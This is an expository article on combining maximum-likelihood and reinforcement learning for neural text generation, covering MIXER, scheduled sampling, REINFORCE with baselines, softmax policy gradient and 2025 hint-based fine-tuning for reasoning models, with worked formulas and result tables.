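# Combining maximum-likelihood and reinforcement learning in early neural text generation

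## What likelihood training and reward training each get wrong

In neural text generation, a neural network produces sentences, such as a translation, a news headline or a reply in a conversation. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers trained these networks in two ways. Likelihood training adjusts the network to raise the probability of each next word in a human-written text, given the true words before it. Reward training adjusts the network to raise the expected score of the texts it generates itself. It uses methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions.

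A network trained only by likelihood is never trained on its own output, and its training ignores the scores researchers later use to judge it. Reward training fixes both problems in principle, but it failed when it started from an untrained network, and when it started from a trained one, it could raise the score while making the text worse. Several research groups therefore combined the two methods.

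### The text generators of 2015

The usual design of the period was the encoder-decoder, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) built one for English-to-French translation in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. Both networks were recurrent, meaning that they processed a sequence one word at a time and carried forward a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarized the earlier words. The encoder read the English sentence and ended with a hidden state of 8,000 numbers, which the decoder used as its starting point for writing the French. At each step the decoder computed a raw score, or logit, for each of 80,000 French words, and the softmax function converted the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program then chose a word and fed it back to the decoder as the next input, repeating until the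 decoder produced an end-of-sentence symbol.

A long sentence is hard to compress into a fixed-length vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the decoder compute a new weighted average of the encoder's states before each word, with the largest weights on the most relevant source words. Researchers later used this mechanism, called attention, in the summarizers and translators they trained with rewards.

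The program also needs a rule for choosing a word from the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word every time. Sampling draws a word at random in proportion to its probability. At each step, beam search extends several partial sentences by one word and keeps a fixed number of the most probable results. It usually finds a more probable sentence than greedy decoding but takes longer. Systems of this period mostly used greedy decoding or beam search at test time, whereas reward training depends on sampling.

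### The likelihood loss and its two defects

Because the decoder writes word by word, the probability of a whole text $y$ for an input $x$ is a product of the probabilities of its words:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $T$ for the length of the text. Likelihood training takes a human-written text $y^*$ and minimizes the negative logarithm of that product:

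$$L_{\text{likelihood}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

In maximum-likelihood training, a word that the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Researchers also call this method cross-entropy training or teacher forcing. The second name refers to feeding the decoder the true previous word at every step, whatever word it would have chosen. The exponential of the average loss per word is the perplexity, which measures how poorly the network predicts the text. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 words has a perplexity of 10,000.

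Likelihood training has a great practical advantage because every word of every example supplies a correct answer. Sutskever and colleagues trained a network on 12 million sentence pairs in about ten days, and it beat a conventional phrase-based translation system.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a combined method called MIXER, identified two defects in likelihood training. The paper called the first one exposure bias. During training the decoder predicts each word from the true preceding words, but at test time it must continue from the words it has generated itself. If it makes an odd choice at the third word, it must predict the fourth from a beginning unlike anything in the training texts, so that prediction is less reliable and a second odd choice becomes more likely. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction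 with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had described the same process a few months earlier. Researchers later disputed how much damage it does in practice.

The second defect is that the loss is calculated one word at a time, while researchers judged the finished text, usually by its overlap with a human reference. For translation they used BLEU. To calculate it, they found the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, took the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowered the result if the output was too short. For summarization they used ROUGE, whose two-word version, ROUGE-2, is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the output. BLEU therefore mainly measures precision, while ROUGE-2 mainly measures recall. Researchers usually multiply both scores by 100.

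A lower likelihood loss does not guarantee a higher BLEU or ROUGE score. If the reference has "killed" and the decoder prefers "shot", the loss is the same as if it had preferred "banana" with the same probability. BLEU cannot simply replace the loss, because ordinary training uses the derivative of the loss, and a count of matching word sequences has no useful derivative. The count stays constant under a small change in the parameters, then jumps when a word changes.

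### Scheduled sampling, a repair without rewards

Bengio and colleagues addressed only exposure bias. Their method, scheduled sampling, keeps the likelihood loss but changes the decoder's input. At each word of a training text, the decoder receives the true previous word with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise receives a word from its own prediction. Training starts with $\epsilon$ at 1, which is plain likelihood training, and then lowers it linearly, exponentially or along an S-shaped curve. At 0, the decoder would see only its own words, as it does at test time. This schedule is a curriculum, meaning that it moves from an easier version of the task to a harder one. The easy phase is necessary because an untrained decoder's words are close to random, and practice on them teaches it little.

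On 5,000 development photographs from MSCOCO, a captioning model trained by likelihood alone reached a BLEU of 28.8, and one trained with scheduled sampling reached 30.6. A decoder that worked from its own words throughout training reached only 11.2. Choosing between the reference words and the model's own words once per caption, instead of at each word, did about as badly. Bengio and colleagues also tried substituting random words from the whole vocabulary. This scored 29.2, so roughly a fifth of the gain from scheduled sampling seems to come from noise in the input, regardless of its source. The group ranked first in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge using scheduled sampling.

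Scheduled sampling still has a flaw, because it changes the decoder's input but not the target. Ranzato and colleagues, who call the method Data as Demonstrator, gave an example in which the human text is "I took a long walk" and the decoder, working from its own output, has so far produced "I took a walk". The target for the fifth position is still the fifth word of the human text, "walk", so the loss rewards the decoder for writing "I took a walk walk". The same problem affects any output that runs one word ahead of or behind the reference, even if it is good English.

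Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that more data would not fix this by analysing two-word texts. When the program replaces the first word of a human text with one from the decoder, the second word no longer has any connection with the word the decoder sees. The best prediction is then the overall frequency of second words. In a language with only two texts, "good morning" and "thank you", equally common, a decoder that trains entirely on its own first words sees "good" followed by the target "morning" half the time and by "you" the other half. It does best by giving each a probability of one half, so a quarter of its output will read "good you".

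For settings between the extremes, Huszár found that the optimum lies between the true distribution and this scrambled one. In the limit, the network would learn which words are common at each position and ignore the words before them. He had no proof of why scheduled sampling still did so well at captioning, but he guessed that training stopped before it reached the bad optimum, and that the schedule and the network's structure happened to help along the way.

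Later criticism concerned the gradient, the list of derivatives used to update each parameter. Bengio and colleagues did not pass the gradient back through the decoder's choice of a substitute word, so training did not correct a choice for making the rest of the sentence worse. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) cites a 2017 finding that the gradient carries too little information to distinguish a local error from one that leads to further errors.

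Ranzato and colleagues compared the method with plain likelihood training, using greedy decoding. It raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.12 in German-English translation and from 27.8 to 28.16 in captioning, but lowered ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 12.18 in headline writing. The method also doesn't fix the second defect, because the loss is still computed word by word.

### Reward training with REINFORCE

Reward training drops the human text as a word-by-word target. The decoder samples a whole text $y$, a program computes its score $R(y)$, for instance its BLEU against the reference, and training raises the expected score. As a loss to minimize:

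$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The sum runs over every possible text. Its gradient looks hopeless to compute, but a short piece of algebra makes it usable, and Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a survey of the field, set it out step by step. The score $R(y)$ does not depend on the parameters once the text is fixed, so only the probability needs a derivative. By the rule for the derivative of a logarithm, $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$. Substitution gives

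$$\nabla L_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient of the expected reward is also an average over the decoder's own texts, so a program can estimate it from samples. REINFORCE, the basic method of this kind, uses a single sample. Training doesn't require the derivative of BLEU or ROUGE because the score enters the calculation only as a number. Exposure bias also disappears because the decoder continues from its own sampled words during training.

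One sample out of an astronomical number of texts gives a very noisy estimate. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the score that the decoder would get on average:

$$\nabla L_{\text{reward}} \approx -(R(y) - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. The baseline's contribution over all texts is $b \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which equals $b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero. This holds as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled words it is used to grade. Ranzato and colleagues predicted the baseline at each step from the decoder's hidden state. In self-critical training, as Shi and colleagues describe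 it, the baseline is the score of the text that the same decoder produces by greedy decoding, so a sample counts as good only if it scores higher than what the system would have written at test time.

The gradients of the two methods look almost alike at the level of the logits. Write $p$ for the list of word probabilities at one step and $\mathbf{1}(w)$ for a list with 1 at the word $w$ and 0 elsewhere. For likelihood training the gradient on the logits is

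$$p - \mathbf{1}(y^*_t)$$

and for REINFORCE it is

$$(R(y) - b)\,\bigl(p - \mathbf{1}(y_t)\bigr)$$

The second formula replaces the human-written word with one sampled from the decoder, and the reward minus the baseline sets the size and direction of the update.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has three words, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The decoder samples B, the finished text earns a reward of 0.3, and the baseline is 0.2. The margin is therefore 0.1, and the gradient is $0.1 \times (0.7,\ 0.2 - 1,\ 0.1)$, or $(0.07, -0.08, 0.01)$. Training moves against the gradient, so the logit of B rises and the other two fall. In likelihood training with A as the human word, the gradient is $(0.7 - 1,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$, or $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, so the logit of A rises and the other two fall. The table also gives the probabilities that would result from one full step applied directly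 to the logits. A real network updates its parameters, which changes the logits less directly.

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Likelihood gradient, human word A | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the likelihood step | 0.788 | 0.137 | 0.075 |
| REINFORCE gradient, sampled word B | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the REINFORCE step | 0.674 | 0.224 | 0.102 |

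If the text had received a reward of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the margin would have been −0.1 and every sign in the REINFORCE gradient would have flipped, making B less likely. Without a baseline, the reward of 0.1 would have made B more likely, as any positive reward would. Over many samples, training would still come to favor the better texts, but slowly.

In the example, the reward of 0.3 is for the whole text, but REINFORCE applies it to every word. If B was a poor choice in an otherwise good sentence, B's probability still goes up. Only averaging over many samples can show which words contributed to the reward, whereas likelihood training provides a target word at every position.

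### Two ways for reward training to fail

An untrained decoder picks words more or less at random. With a vocabulary of $W$ words and texts of length $T$, it chooses among $W^T$ possible texts. Ranzato and colleagues put $W$ at around 10,000 or more and $T$ at 10 to 30, so even a ten-word headline has about $10^{40}$ candidates.

The size of the space matters more because BLEU and ROUGE-2 barely distinguish one bad text from another, so the decoder gets little guidance for gradual improvement. Ten words drawn uniformly at random from a 10,000-word vocabulary share a two-word sequence with a ten-word reference about once in 1.2 million tries. Otherwise, the ROUGE-2 reward is zero and a good baseline is practically zero, so REINFORCE has practically no signal to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues tried REINFORCE alone on summarization, translation and captioning and never got it to converge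 in a reasonable time.

Suppose the reward is 1 for the human text and 0 for everything else. The expected reward is then the probability of the human text, and its gradient is the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by that probability. Likelihood training computes its gradient directly on the human text, while REINFORCE gets a reward only when the model happens to sample that text. The two gradients point in the same direction, but at the start of training the expected-reward gradient is smaller by a factor of about $10^{40}$ for the ten-word headline.

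The obvious solution is a warm start, in which reward training begins from a network already trained by likelihood. On one of Ranzato and colleagues' data sets, a good trained model had a perplexity of about 50, against about 10,000 for a random one. A perplexity of 50 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely words at each step instead of the whole vocabulary. The trained model's samples are mostly recognizable sentences, and some score better than others, so REINFORCE can learn from the differences.

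Once the decoder can find high-scoring outputs, flaws in the score become the problem. Lin (2004) gave an example in a workshop presentation on ROUGE. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate contains one of the reference's three two-word sequences, "the gunman", so each gets a ROUGE-2 of one third. The second candidate reverses who killed whom and is ungrammatical, but a decoder trained on ROUGE-2 gets the same reward for both.

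Likelihood training offers some protection against unreadable output, because people wrote every word of its target texts. The reward loss depends only on the score. The expected score is a weighted average of the scores of individual texts, so it is highest when the decoder puts all its probability on the top-scoring text for each input, even if that text is unreadable.

Huszár's paper makes a related argument that the two approaches have opposite biases. Likelihood training penalizes a model severely for giving a human text almost no probability, but only indirectly for giving probability to texts no one would write, so a model too simple to fit the data spreads its probability too widely. If training instead scores the model's own samples by how plausible a human would find them, and nothing rewards variety, the ideal model produces the single most plausible text every time. This would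 happen even with a perfect measure of plausibility, and BLEU and ROUGE are much cruder measures.

Ranzato and colleagues measured a mild form of the problem in their summarization experiments. Compared with likelihood training alone, training with ROUGE-2 as the reward raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. Training with BLEU as the reward raised BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. A gain on the score used for training is therefore weak evidence of better text. The fall in BLEU does not prove that the ROUGE-trained headlines were worse to read, because the two scores treat length differently and BLEU is also an imperfect measure of quality. Human judgment can support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues report that training the news summarizer of Paulus and colleagues on the reward alone raised ROUGE but left the summaries hard to read.

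### Four ways of combining them

Researchers of 2015 to 2017 combined likelihood training and reward training in four ways:

- Gradual hand-over: likelihood training covers the whole text at first, and reward training takes over more of it in stages, as in MIXER.
- Weighted sum: a single loss, or mixed objective, adds a likelihood term and a reward term, and a chosen weight sets the balance.
- Likelihood score inside the reward: the decoder trains on rewards, and part of each reward is the probability that a likelihood-trained model gives to the text.
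- Alternating updates: training switches between separate likelihood steps on human text and reward steps on generated text, without adding the two losses together.

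## Handing over from likelihood to reward gradually: MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues designed MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) so that REINFORCE would not start from a random decoder. Reward training first replaces likelihood training on the last few words of each text, then gradually extends towards the beginning.

### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the decoder by likelihood alone for a fixed number of epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data.
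2. Place a boundary a few words before the end of the text. Up to the boundary, feed the decoder the human text and apply the likelihood loss. Beyond it, let the decoder sample each word and feed that word back as the next input.
3. When the decoder produces the end-of-sentence symbol or reaches the maximum length, compute the reward and apply REINFORCE to the sampled words.
4. After a few epochs, move the boundary towards the start by the same number of words, and repeat.

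With the boundary after word $s$, the gradient for one training text is

$$\nabla L_s \approx -\sum_{t=1}^{s} \nabla \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x) \;-\; \sum_{t=s+1}^{T} (R(y) - b_t)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where $y$ is the text that begins with the $s$ human words and continues with the sampled ones. No adjustable weight balances the two sums. Each human word counts in full, while each sampled word counts in proportion to the margin between the reward and the baseline. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, that margin is usually well below 1, so likelihood supplies most of the gradient in the early stages.

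Starting reinforcement learning at the end of the text keeps the search small. The headline task had an output vocabulary of 6,828 words, which allows about 47 million two-word endings but more than $10^{57}$ texts of fifteen words. The decoder begins each search from a human-written opening, which it has already learned to continue sensibly. Credit is also easier to assign, because any difference in reward between two samples comes from two or three words instead of the whole text.

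The baseline $b_t$ comes from a linear predictor, which estimates the final reward by multiplying the decoder's hidden state at step $t$ by a list of learned weights. Ranzato and colleagues trained it to minimize the squared difference between its estimate and the reward the text actually received. The estimate depends only on the earlier words, as an unbiased baseline must. They also stopped the predictor's error from flowing back into the decoder, to avoid a feedback loop in which the decoder could change its hidden states to make the reward easier to predict rather than to write better text. A poor estimate still slows training, and they named better baselines as future work.

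### The headline schedule, epoch by epoch

A search over settings led Ranzato and colleagues to 20 epochs of likelihood training for headlines, then steps of two words with five epochs at each step. The maximum length was 15 words. If the boundary moves from 15 to 13 and on down to 1, training takes 55 epochs:

| Epochs | Words under likelihood | Words under REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 15 | 0 |
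| 21–25 | 13 | 2 |
| 26–30 | 11 | 4 |
| 31–35 | 9 | 6 |
| 36–40 | 7 | 8 |
| 41–45 | 5 | 10 |
| 46–50 | 3 | 12 |
| 51–55 | 1 | 14 |

The last two positions get 35 epochs of reward training, while the second and third words get only five. The average headline had about ten words. If the boundary is counted from the maximum length, as in the paper's diagram, a headline of average length is trained only with likelihood until epoch 31.

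In the paper's main text, the schedule continues until REINFORCE trains the whole sequence, but in the diagram's caption it stops with one word still under likelihood. The settings fit the caption. Image captioning used the same numbers as headlines, and translation used a maximum of 25 words, 25 likelihood epochs and steps of three, which also leaves exactly one word under likelihood, after 65 epochs.

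On either reading, almost nothing keeps the decoder close to human text during the last stage, apart from the stage being short. Likelihood training has shaped the decoder's starting point, but if the decoder produces a badly written headline that scores highly in epoch 52, no likelihood term on the later words counteracts it.

### Results on three tasks

For headline writing, the decoder, a small recurrent network with 128 hidden units, read the first sentence of a news article and produced the headline. It was trained on 179,414 pairs from Gigaword, a large news archive. For German-English translation, the group used about 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talk subtitles. For captioning, they used about 80,000 MSCOCO photographs and scored each caption against whichever of five human captions gave the highest BLEU.

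They compared MIXER with likelihood training, scheduled sampling, and another method of their own, end-to-end backprop. End-to-end backprop gives the decoder a weighted blend of its most probable words as its next input, instead of a single word, so ordinary derivatives can pass through the choice. It exposes the decoder to its own predictions but keeps the word-by-word likelihood loss. All scores in the table come from greedy decoding on test data.

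| Task and score | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | End-to-end backprop | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER came first on every task. Its gain over likelihood training was 25 percent for headlines, 17 percent for translation and 5 percent for captioning.

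On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding scored higher than any of the other methods with beam search. It was also at least ten times faster than a likelihood-trained decoder that kept ten partial sentences. Beam search improved MIXER's output further, but the gain varied by task.

### What produced the gain

Ranzato and colleagues attributed the improvement to MIXER fixing both defects of likelihood training. Scheduled sampling addresses only exposure bias, so comparing its scores with MIXER's gives a rough estimate of how much each fix contributes.

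In translation, scheduled sampling alone achieved 2.38 of MIXER's 2.99-point gain, or about four fifths. In captioning it achieved about a quarter. In headline writing it lowered the score by 0.83, so it explains none of MIXER's gain there. The reward therefore seems to have mattered most for headlines and least for translation, where MIXER led scheduled sampling by only 0.61 points and the paper gives no error estimate. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because scheduled sampling's misaligned targets may have caused its low headline score.

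The gain on headline generation also depends on the choice of score, since training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU below the likelihood model's. Training on BLEU instead still produced about two thirds of the ROUGE-2 gain. That part is more likely to be a real improvement, since the decoder was trained on a different measure. The remaining third may come from fitting the peculiarities of ROUGE-2, which can favor longer headlines.

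The evidence is stronger for MIXER's warm start than for its gradual hand-over. REINFORCE alone never converged, and the mixture of likelihood and REINFORCE without the moving boundary also failed to learn from a random start. These failures support the warm start, but they don't show that a decoder with a warm start also needs the gradual hand-over. The paper notes that earlier work in computer vision and speech recognition had pretrained by likelihood and then switched directly to REINFORCE. It reports that the more gradual schedule was important on all three text tasks, but gives no scores for a direct switch.

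Ranzato and colleagues published sample headlines with these results but no human ratings. They used BLEU and ROUGE both as training targets and to measure success, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have preferred the output.

### Human ratings from sentence simplification

Zhang and Lapata (2017) later used the schedule in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and did include human judges. They trained an encoder-decoder to rewrite complicated sentences in plainer English. On this task, a decoder trained by likelihood learns to copy, and often returns the sentence almost unchanged, because most of the words in the simplified sentences also appear in the originals. The figure is 73 percent in Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors had rewritten for children.

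Their reward was a weighted sum of three scores:

- Simplicity, with weight 1, came mainly from SARI, a measure that compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with those in a human simplification.
- Relevance, with weight 0.25, was the similarity between numerical representations of the original and the output.
- Fluency, with weight 0.5, was the average probability per word under a separate language model that had learned from simple sentences.

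After likelihood pretraining, Zhang and Lapata trained the first 24 words of each target with likelihood and the rest with REINFORCE. They moved the boundary three words towards the start every two epochs until it reached the start, which took about 16 epochs. Their baseline was a linear predictor like MIXER's. Dialogue researchers had adopted a similar schedule a year earlier.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the output for 100 Newsela test sentences on a five-point scale. Compared with the likelihood model, reward training raised simplicity, the quality that the reward targeted, from 2.56 to 3.10, a statistically significant difference. There was no clear loss in fluency, which went from 3.63 to 3.65, or in adequacy, the preservation of meaning, which went from 2.99 to 2.94. Average output length fell from 17.0 to 14.2 words, much closer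 to the 12.7 words of the human versions, and most of the extra edits were deletions.

On their own, the automatic scores would have been more confusing. On Newsela, SARI rose from 24.12 to 27.37 and BLEU from 21.70 to 23.21. On WikiSmall, a set of sentence pairs from the ordinary and simple English Wikipedias, SARI doubled from 13.61 to 27.48 while BLEU fell from 47.93 to 34.53. Copying is even more common in the Wikipedia data, at 83 percent of target words, so a decoder that returns its input gets a high BLEU score. The fall in BLEU is therefore partly a sign that the decoder has stopped copying.

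These ratings are the best evidence that a MIXER-style schedule can produce readable text by the end of training, but they do not isolate the schedule's effect. The reward included a fluency score, which may have kept the sentences grammatical after the likelihood terms were gone. Zhang and Lapata did not test the same reward without the moving boundary.

### Training without a warm start

In *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, Ding and Soricut (2017) also challenged the warm start, arguing that likelihood pretraining and baselines both compensated for a badly chosen objective. REINFORCE draws its training texts from the decoder alone, but they proposed drawing them from a distribution that depends on both the decoder and the reward.

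In place of the expected reward, they maximized

$$V = \log \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(y))$$

The derivative of a logarithm puts the sum in the denominator, and the rule $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$ then gives

$$\nabla V = \sum_{y} q(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(y))}{\sum_{y'} p_\theta(y' \mid x)\, \exp(R(y'))}$$

This has the form of a likelihood gradient. The decoder learns to make a target text more probable, but the target comes from $q$ instead of the human data. A text is a likely target if the decoder already assigns it a high probability, if it earns a high reward, or both.

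The new objective alone would not solve the cold start. With a reward of at most 1, the factor $\exp(R)$ is at most about 2.7, and multiplying a probability of $10^{-40}$ by 2.7 makes almost no difference. The reward must be given a much larger weight, and the program must be able to sample from $q$ without listing every possible text. Ding and Soricut dealt with both problems by splitting the reward into one increment per word, equal to the amount by which that word raises the ROUGE score of the text so far. At each position, the program picks a word with probability proportional to its decoder probability times the exponential of its weighted increment.

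The weight takes one of two values, chosen at random for each word. At 10,000, the reward almost entirely determines the word. At 0, the word is sampled from the decoder's probabilities alone and does not enter the loss. Leaving it out does not change the gradient on average, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias REINFORCE. The scheme is called bang-bang, after control systems that switch between two extremes.

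Their example uses the reference caption "a man is sitting in the park". Suppose the bang-bang method selects "a man is" by reward, then lets the decoder choose freely, and the decoder writes "in". If the method selects the next word by reward, it selects "the", because "in the" continues a phrase of the reference. Scheduled sampling would have trained the decoder to write "in" again, because "in" is the fifth word of the reference. The bang-bang method thus removes the misaligned target that Ranzato and colleagues had criticized.

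The share of words that the decoder chooses freely sets the balance between the two kinds of training. When that share is zero, every target word comes from the reference and the method is identical to likelihood training. The human text is therefore always part of training. It enters through the reward increments, which supply a good next word at most positions, much as likelihood training does. Ding and Soricut could eliminate the separate pretraining stage because ROUGE can grade a partial text against a reference. A negotiation score that arrives only at the end of a conversation provides no such increments.

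The experiments tested the method on about six million Gigaword article-headline pairs and on MSCOCO captions. Headline scores are ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The comparison included reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), which trains by likelihood on variations of the human text, favoring those with high rewards.

| Method | Headlines, ROUGE-L | Captions, CIDEr |
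|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 35.2 | 0.94 |
| RAML | 36.4 | 0.97 |
| Softmax policy gradient, best setting | 37.8 | 1.01 |

CIDEr is an automatic score for captions. The best share of free choices was 40 percent for headlines and 60 percent for captions. Training took about as many steps as likelihood training. The standard errors on the headline scores were 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the lead on headlines is unlikely to be noise.

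Reward training from scratch still produced degenerate text, including headlines that repeated words, such as "US R&B singer Marie Marie Marie Marie". Ding and Soricut added a penalty for repeating the previous word and another for ending before the reference does. They kept the repetition penalty on at test time, so some of the measured gain may come from this decoding rule rather than from training.

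"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" makes a weaker case against ordinary policy gradients than it does for MIXER. It tested a simple version without a baseline, which learned nothing from scratch and could not improve a likelihood-trained model either. That result supports using a baseline, but MIXER already had one, and the paper did not compare MIXER with ordinary policy gradients that used one too.

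### Partial solutions for reasoning models

In 2025, researchers used MIXER's moving boundary again to train large language models to solve mathematical problems. These models first learn by likelihood on a large body of general text (pretraining). Developers then train them further, either by likelihood on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) or by reward, often with a program that checks the final answer. A model that never reaches the right answer to a hard problem gets no useful reward, which is the same difficulty Ranzato and colleagues had with random decoders.

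*UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) describes a solution as a path through a tree with $B$ choices at each of $H$ steps. It proves that, for any method that learns from rewards alone, some problem requires exploring at least $B^H/4$ complete paths before the method succeeds half the time. With ten choices at each of ten steps, that is 2.5 billion paths. The paper's method, unified fine-tuning, can succeed with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with $H$. The $B^H/4$ bound is for the worst case, and a pretrained model that is already likely to choose sensible steps can do far better on ordinary problems.

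The method is very close to MIXER. The model receives the problem and the opening of a worked solution, called the hint, and writes the rest. With a hint of length $\ell$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{UFT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-R(y) + \beta D - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)\right]$$

The reward term applies to the model's continuation, and the last term trains the model on the hint by maximum likelihood. $D$ is a divergence penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the word probabilities of a fixed reference model. It applies only to the continuation. MIXER had no such penalty. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of both the penalty and the likelihood term.

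Liu and colleagues also changed how the boundary moves. Worked solutions in their data rarely exceed ten sentences, so shortening all the hints by one sentence together changes the task abruptly, and training became unstable. They instead drew each hint's length at random around a target that falls smoothly to zero. When the target is half of a ten-sentence solution, 89 percent of hints have between three and seven sentences. In their test on a half-billion-parameter model, training converged faster with this method than with hints shortened in stages. An earlier method used random hint lengths throughout training but never phased the hints out, which can make performance collapse at test time, when no hints are available.

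Another of their tests separates two benefits that MIXER had combined. Hints make the search easier, and the likelihood term teaches the model the hints. When they kept the shrinking hints but removed the likelihood term, the model did worse than one trained by likelihood first and reward second. With the term restored, small models caught up. The model therefore had to learn from the part of the solution it was given, as well as start from it.

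Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, reached the same conclusion with a different design, Prefix-RFT. For each problem, the model writes several solutions on its own and one that continues from the opening of a demonstration. A program checks all the answers, and each solution's margin depends on how its reward compares with the group average. The demonstration's opening receives the same margin as the solution that continues it. Suppose the model writes seven solutions alone and one from the opening. If only the last is correct, its reward is 1 against a group average of one eighth, and training strongly reinforces the opening. If all eight are correct, the margin is zero and training does not reinforce the opening.

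The hand-over therefore depends partly on how well the model does on each problem, whereas MIXER's followed a fixed schedule. Huang and colleagues also used a schedule, in which openings are long at first and later range from very short to long. Replacing it with random lengths throughout lowered the results, but they remained better than those of either likelihood or reward training alone. When the openings served only as hints and the model was not trained on them, performance fell to about the level of reward training alone.

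The model often gives demonstration words low probabilities, so their gradients can overwhelm the others. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues updated only the 20 percent of demonstration words at which the model was most uncertain. When they used 80 percent, the model soon began to imitate the length of the demonstrations instead of improving its answers.

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, and about 46,000 problems with solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks and over three tests of general reasoning.

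| Training after pretraining | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Likelihood only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reward only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Likelihood, then reward | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Unified fine-tuning | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |

Prefix-RFT scored 6.3 points higher in mathematics than reward training alone. Another method, LUFFY, uses complete demonstrations in the same kind of group comparison and reached 50.1. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from comparing demonstrations with the model's own attempts, and less from shortening the demonstrations.

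Unified fine-tuning did slightly worse than reward training alone in this comparison, although Liu and colleagues had found that it generally beat both likelihood and reward training. They tested smaller models, of up to three billion parameters, which have more to learn from worked solutions. Huang and colleagues were also running a competitor's method, and small differences in training settings can affect the results.

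### Skipping the supervised stage

In the same experiments, reward training raised the pretrained Qwen model's mathematics average from 19.0 to 45.5 without any prior likelihood training on solutions. This is still a warm start in the 2015 sense, because pretraining is itself likelihood training on an enormous scale. The model could already solve some of the problems, so its own attempts produced rewards to learn from. The result therefore does not contradict Ranzato and colleagues, whose decoder began with random parameters.

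An additional likelihood stage raised the final mathematics score by 2.7 points but lowered the general reasoning score by 12.5. In a smaller programming test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, likelihood training on demonstrations cut the share of correct solutions on the MBPP+ benchmark from 35.9 to 6.3 percent. Reward training then raised it to 50.0 percent, but reward training without the likelihood stage reached 61.3 percent. The programming experiment was preliminary, and different demonstrations might have done less damage. But it shows that a likelihood stage can make a pretrained model worse, which is very unlikely with a decoder that starts from random weights.

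The main argument for keeping some supervision is that reward training can do poorly on hard problems. Huang and colleagues collected 256 training problems on which an earlier run of reward training had done poorly. After a new run of reward training, the model found a correct answer within 16 attempts on 14 percent of them, compared with 85 percent after likelihood training. The comparison is biased toward likelihood training because that method had access to the solutions and the problems were chosen for reward training's poor results on them.

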